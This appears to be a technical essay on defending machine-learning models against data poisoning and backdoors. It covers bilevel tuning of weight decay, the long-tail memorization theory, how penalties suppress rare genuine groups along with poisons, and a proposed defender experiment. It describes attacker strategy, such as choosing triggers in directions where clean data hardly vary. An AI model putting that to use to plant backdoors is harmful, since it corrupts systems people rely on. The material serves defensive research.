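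This method depends mainly on the trusted set. Ordinary cross-validation splits one dataset several ways, so if the data are poisoned, every validation split is too. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used only 500 trusted images for two tasks and 1,000 for the third. With the relearned penalty, a smaller trusted set gave lower test error on the digits and the clothing, but higher error on CIFAR-10. One reason a larger set can raise error is that their attacker also knows the trusted set, and more trusted images help the attacker design poison that works on new images.

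They describe the attacker as worst-case, and it does have worst-case knowledge. But the gradient search can miss the most damaging poison set, so the worst possible attack may do more damage than the one they measured.

### How much of this applies to a backdoor?

The method works because the attack raises the loss that the defender is monitoring, which a backdoor attacker does not aim to do. In their general formulation, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the attacker pursue a different goal on a different set of target examples, which would cover backdoors, but they leave targeted attacks to future work. The defender would then minimise clean loss while the attacker maximised success on triggered inputs, and nothing would force the defender to react to the attack.

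In the two-weight model, clean accuracy is still somewhat informative about attack success. When the variance along the trigger is 1, both depend on the same ratio of weights, so the λ with the best clean accuracy also has the lowest attack success, whatever the attacker does. If the attacker trains with a trigger of strength 45, raising λ from 0 to 100 lowers trusted accuracy from 97.7% to 95.3% and raises attack success from 7% to 86%. A defender who relearned λ would correctly reject the heavy penalty. But the difference in accuracy is at most a couple of points, and it vanishes for the attacker's best triggers, which lie in directions where clean data hardly vary. For those triggers, relearning λ on trusted clean images would return the value the defender would have picked without any attack.

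A defender can make a successful backdoor raise the validation loss by adding triggered images with their *correct* labels to the trusted set. The two-level method then applies again, but only for triggers the defender thought of. The 2021 paper's advice to readjust hyperparameters regularly carries over more easily, because both the data and the likely amount of poison change, and a λ that was adequate for last year's dataset may not be for a larger one.

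### Fifty poisons and fifty rare birds

A penalty that makes the model ignore 50 poisoned images may also make it ignore 50 correctly labelled photographs of an unusual bird. In the kernel model of *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, a small group's influence depends on its size and on how alike its members are, not on whether an attacker made it.

Genuine rare examples may even fare worse than poison. The poisons all carry the same trigger, so they can be near-copies of one another, whereas 50 photographs of a bird differ in pose, light and background. If any two members of a group of m have similarity s (and each has similarity 1 to itself), the same algebra gives the group's influence on a new member as

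$$\frac{ms}{n\lambda + 1 + (m-1)s}$$

| nλ | 50 poisons (s = 1) | 50 rare birds (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 72% |
| 50 | 50% | 23% |
| 500 | 9% | 3% |

The penalty that halves the influence of the poison cuts that of the birds to less than a quarter. This comparison ignores the rest of the data, which usually helps the model learn the birds. An unusual bird still has feathers, and thousands of other images teach the model that feathers mean "bird". For a poisoned frog, thousands of clean frog images counteract the false label. The comparison is fairest for rare groups that look unlike the rest of their class.

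### Why models memorise rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proposed what others now call the long-tail theory, which addresses how much accuracy depends on such groups. It treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, a few common and most rare. A training set will contain exactly one example from many of the rare ones. That example may represent a group that makes up one in 50,000 images, in which case learning its label helps on future images. Or it may be an outlier that will never recur, or a labelling mistake. A learner can't tell which from one example, so to fit the useful ones it has to fit the useless ones too.

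Feldman calculates how much limiting memorization raises the expected error under the Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed distribution in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 items and n = 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples appear once, and each one the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the expected error. A learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error of about 15%. Feldman names regularization as one of the ways of limiting memorization that raise the error in this way.

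The theory is about single examples, and an attacker usually plants more than one, but a small cluster poses the same difficulty. If images with a certain white square are all labeled as airplanes, a defender can't tell from the training data alone whether the square is a trigger or part of an airline's logo.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by training thousands of image networks on random 70% subsets of the data. They measured how strongly each training image was memorised by how much more likely networks were to predict its label when they had trained on it than when they had not. They also looked for training images that noticeably improved predictions on particular test images. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such training-test pairs, covering 888 test images, and 774 of those test images were paired with only one training image.

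Removing the influential training images lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, but accuracy on the 888 test images they influenced fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. An owner who checked only overall accuracy would see a modest loss and miss that the model had lost more than a third of its accuracy on those images. Some of the influential training images are near-duplicates of the test images they influenced. Near-duplicates are common in CIFAR-100 and exaggerate the benefit of memorising, though Feldman and Zhang report that more than 80% of the influences they found were weaker than is typical of near-duplicates.

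One study deleted training examples, which is harsher than penalising the weights. It also found that memorization happens mostly in a network's earlier layers. When only the last layer was retrained on fixed features, 38 training images counted as memorised, against 18,099 with full training. In networks with batch normalization, weight decay acts like a ridge penalty mainly on the last layer, so it may suppress rare examples less than the kernel model suggests.

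*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the result as support for the theory, but warns that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong.

### Does weight decay hurt rare groups?

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* that the regularization strength with the best average accuracy can give very poor accuracy on particular classes. This happens with weight decay as well as with data augmentation. In *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) found that augmentation reduced accuracy on individual ImageNet classes by up to 20%.

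In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) examined how weight decay affects the learning of rare words. They trained language models on film reviews with AdamW, using five random seeds per decay setting. As the decay rose from 0 to 1, the average training loss increased by a third, from 0.051 to 0.068. With every token type counted equally, however rare, the loss increased to about two and a half times its starting value, from 0.066 to 0.163.

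These figures describe training loss, so they do not show whether the models got worse on new text. Accuracy averaged over token types fell only from 98.80% to 98.71%, so the models still picked the right rare tokens but with less confidence. At a decay of 0.1, a more common setting, the balanced loss was only 0.070.

Other work suggests the opposite. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (2022) studied datasets where some classes have far fewer images than others. A loss that gives rare classes more weight raised accuracy only from 46.08% to 47.09%, but adding tuned weight decay raised it to 52.42%. *Prototype-Anchored Learning for Learning with Imperfect Annotations* (2022) also reports higher accuracy on an unbalanced CIFAR-100 with a weight decay of 0.001 than with 0.00005, although the network fitted its training data less well. This is plausibly because networks learn larger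 weights for common classes, and decay reduces the difference.

That remedy can also increase the weight of poisoned examples. If the attacker has chosen a rare class as the target, a loss that counts each example of that class ten times also counts each poisoned example ten times. I infer this from the arithmetic and know of no experiment that measures it.

The test by Zhu and colleagues is the closest match to the case of the 50 birds. The bottleneck that stopped the model from learning a trigger also sharply cut its accuracy on a small second task.

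### A sweep that a defender could run

A defender can plant triggers in a copy of their own data and measure how each setting affects whether the model learns them. To be useful, the test needs to measure attack success across a range of poison fractions at each strength. For 50,000 images, poison counts of 0, 50, 160, 500, 1,600 and 5,000 would cover the range in which attack success for the patch trigger in *BackdoorBench* rises from nothing to 95%. The strengths should run from the usual setting up to one where clean accuracy clearly suffers.

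In a small simulation, Wang and colleagues tried three trigger lengths in five directions, repeated every experiment 20 times and chose the smoothing of their model by cross-validation. They recorded the poisoned model's error on clean and triggered inputs, and the error of a model trained without poison, which shows how much of the clean error the attack caused. They used a single poison fraction, 20%, so the simulation doesn't show how the errors change with the amount of poison.

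For images, the triggers should include at least a small patch, a faint pattern over the whole picture and a patch that is bolder in training than in testing.

Lelle measured a standard deviation of 17 points across runs on the steep part of a curve. With that much variation, a 10-point difference between two settings reaches twice its standard error only with about 23 runs of each, using different seeds. Fitting a curve through the results at all the poison counts and comparing the poison budgets for 50% success takes fewer runs, because every run contributes to the estimate.

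*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) trained a small language model on artificial data with known token frequencies. When Adam averaged its squared gradients over a short window (β₂ = 0.95), the model typically gave rare tokens about 7% of their true probability, or about 11% with AdamW. At the more common β₂ = 0.999, the bias was too small to measure. A defender who changes the optimizer along with the weight decay in a sweep could therefore mistake one effect for the other.

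The defender should report accuracy on the smallest classes and on known minorities within classes, using enough test images to detect a change. With 100 images and 70% accuracy, the standard error is 4.6 points. A stricter control is to vary the size of a genuine group as one would vary the amount of poison. The defender picks a group with plenty of images, trains with only 50 of them, then 160, then 500, and finds how many the model needs to learn the group at each λ. If a penalty triples both the number of poisoned images an attack needs and the number of genuine images the group needs, it suppresses rare groups as much as it suppresses the backdoor.

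Five strengths, three triggers, the six poison counts and five seeds require 400 runs, since all the triggers can share the runs without poison. At 42 minutes per run, as in Granziol and Flynn's experiments, that is about 12 days on one machine, not counting the control for rare groups. Locating the steep part first with a few single runs would cut this considerably.

The defender should also hold back one kind of trigger when choosing λ. They can choose the λ with the lowest worst-case attack success rate on the other triggers, then test it on the held-back one. If the held-back trigger succeeds much more often, the chosen λ is tuned to the triggers used to select it and may not protect against others.
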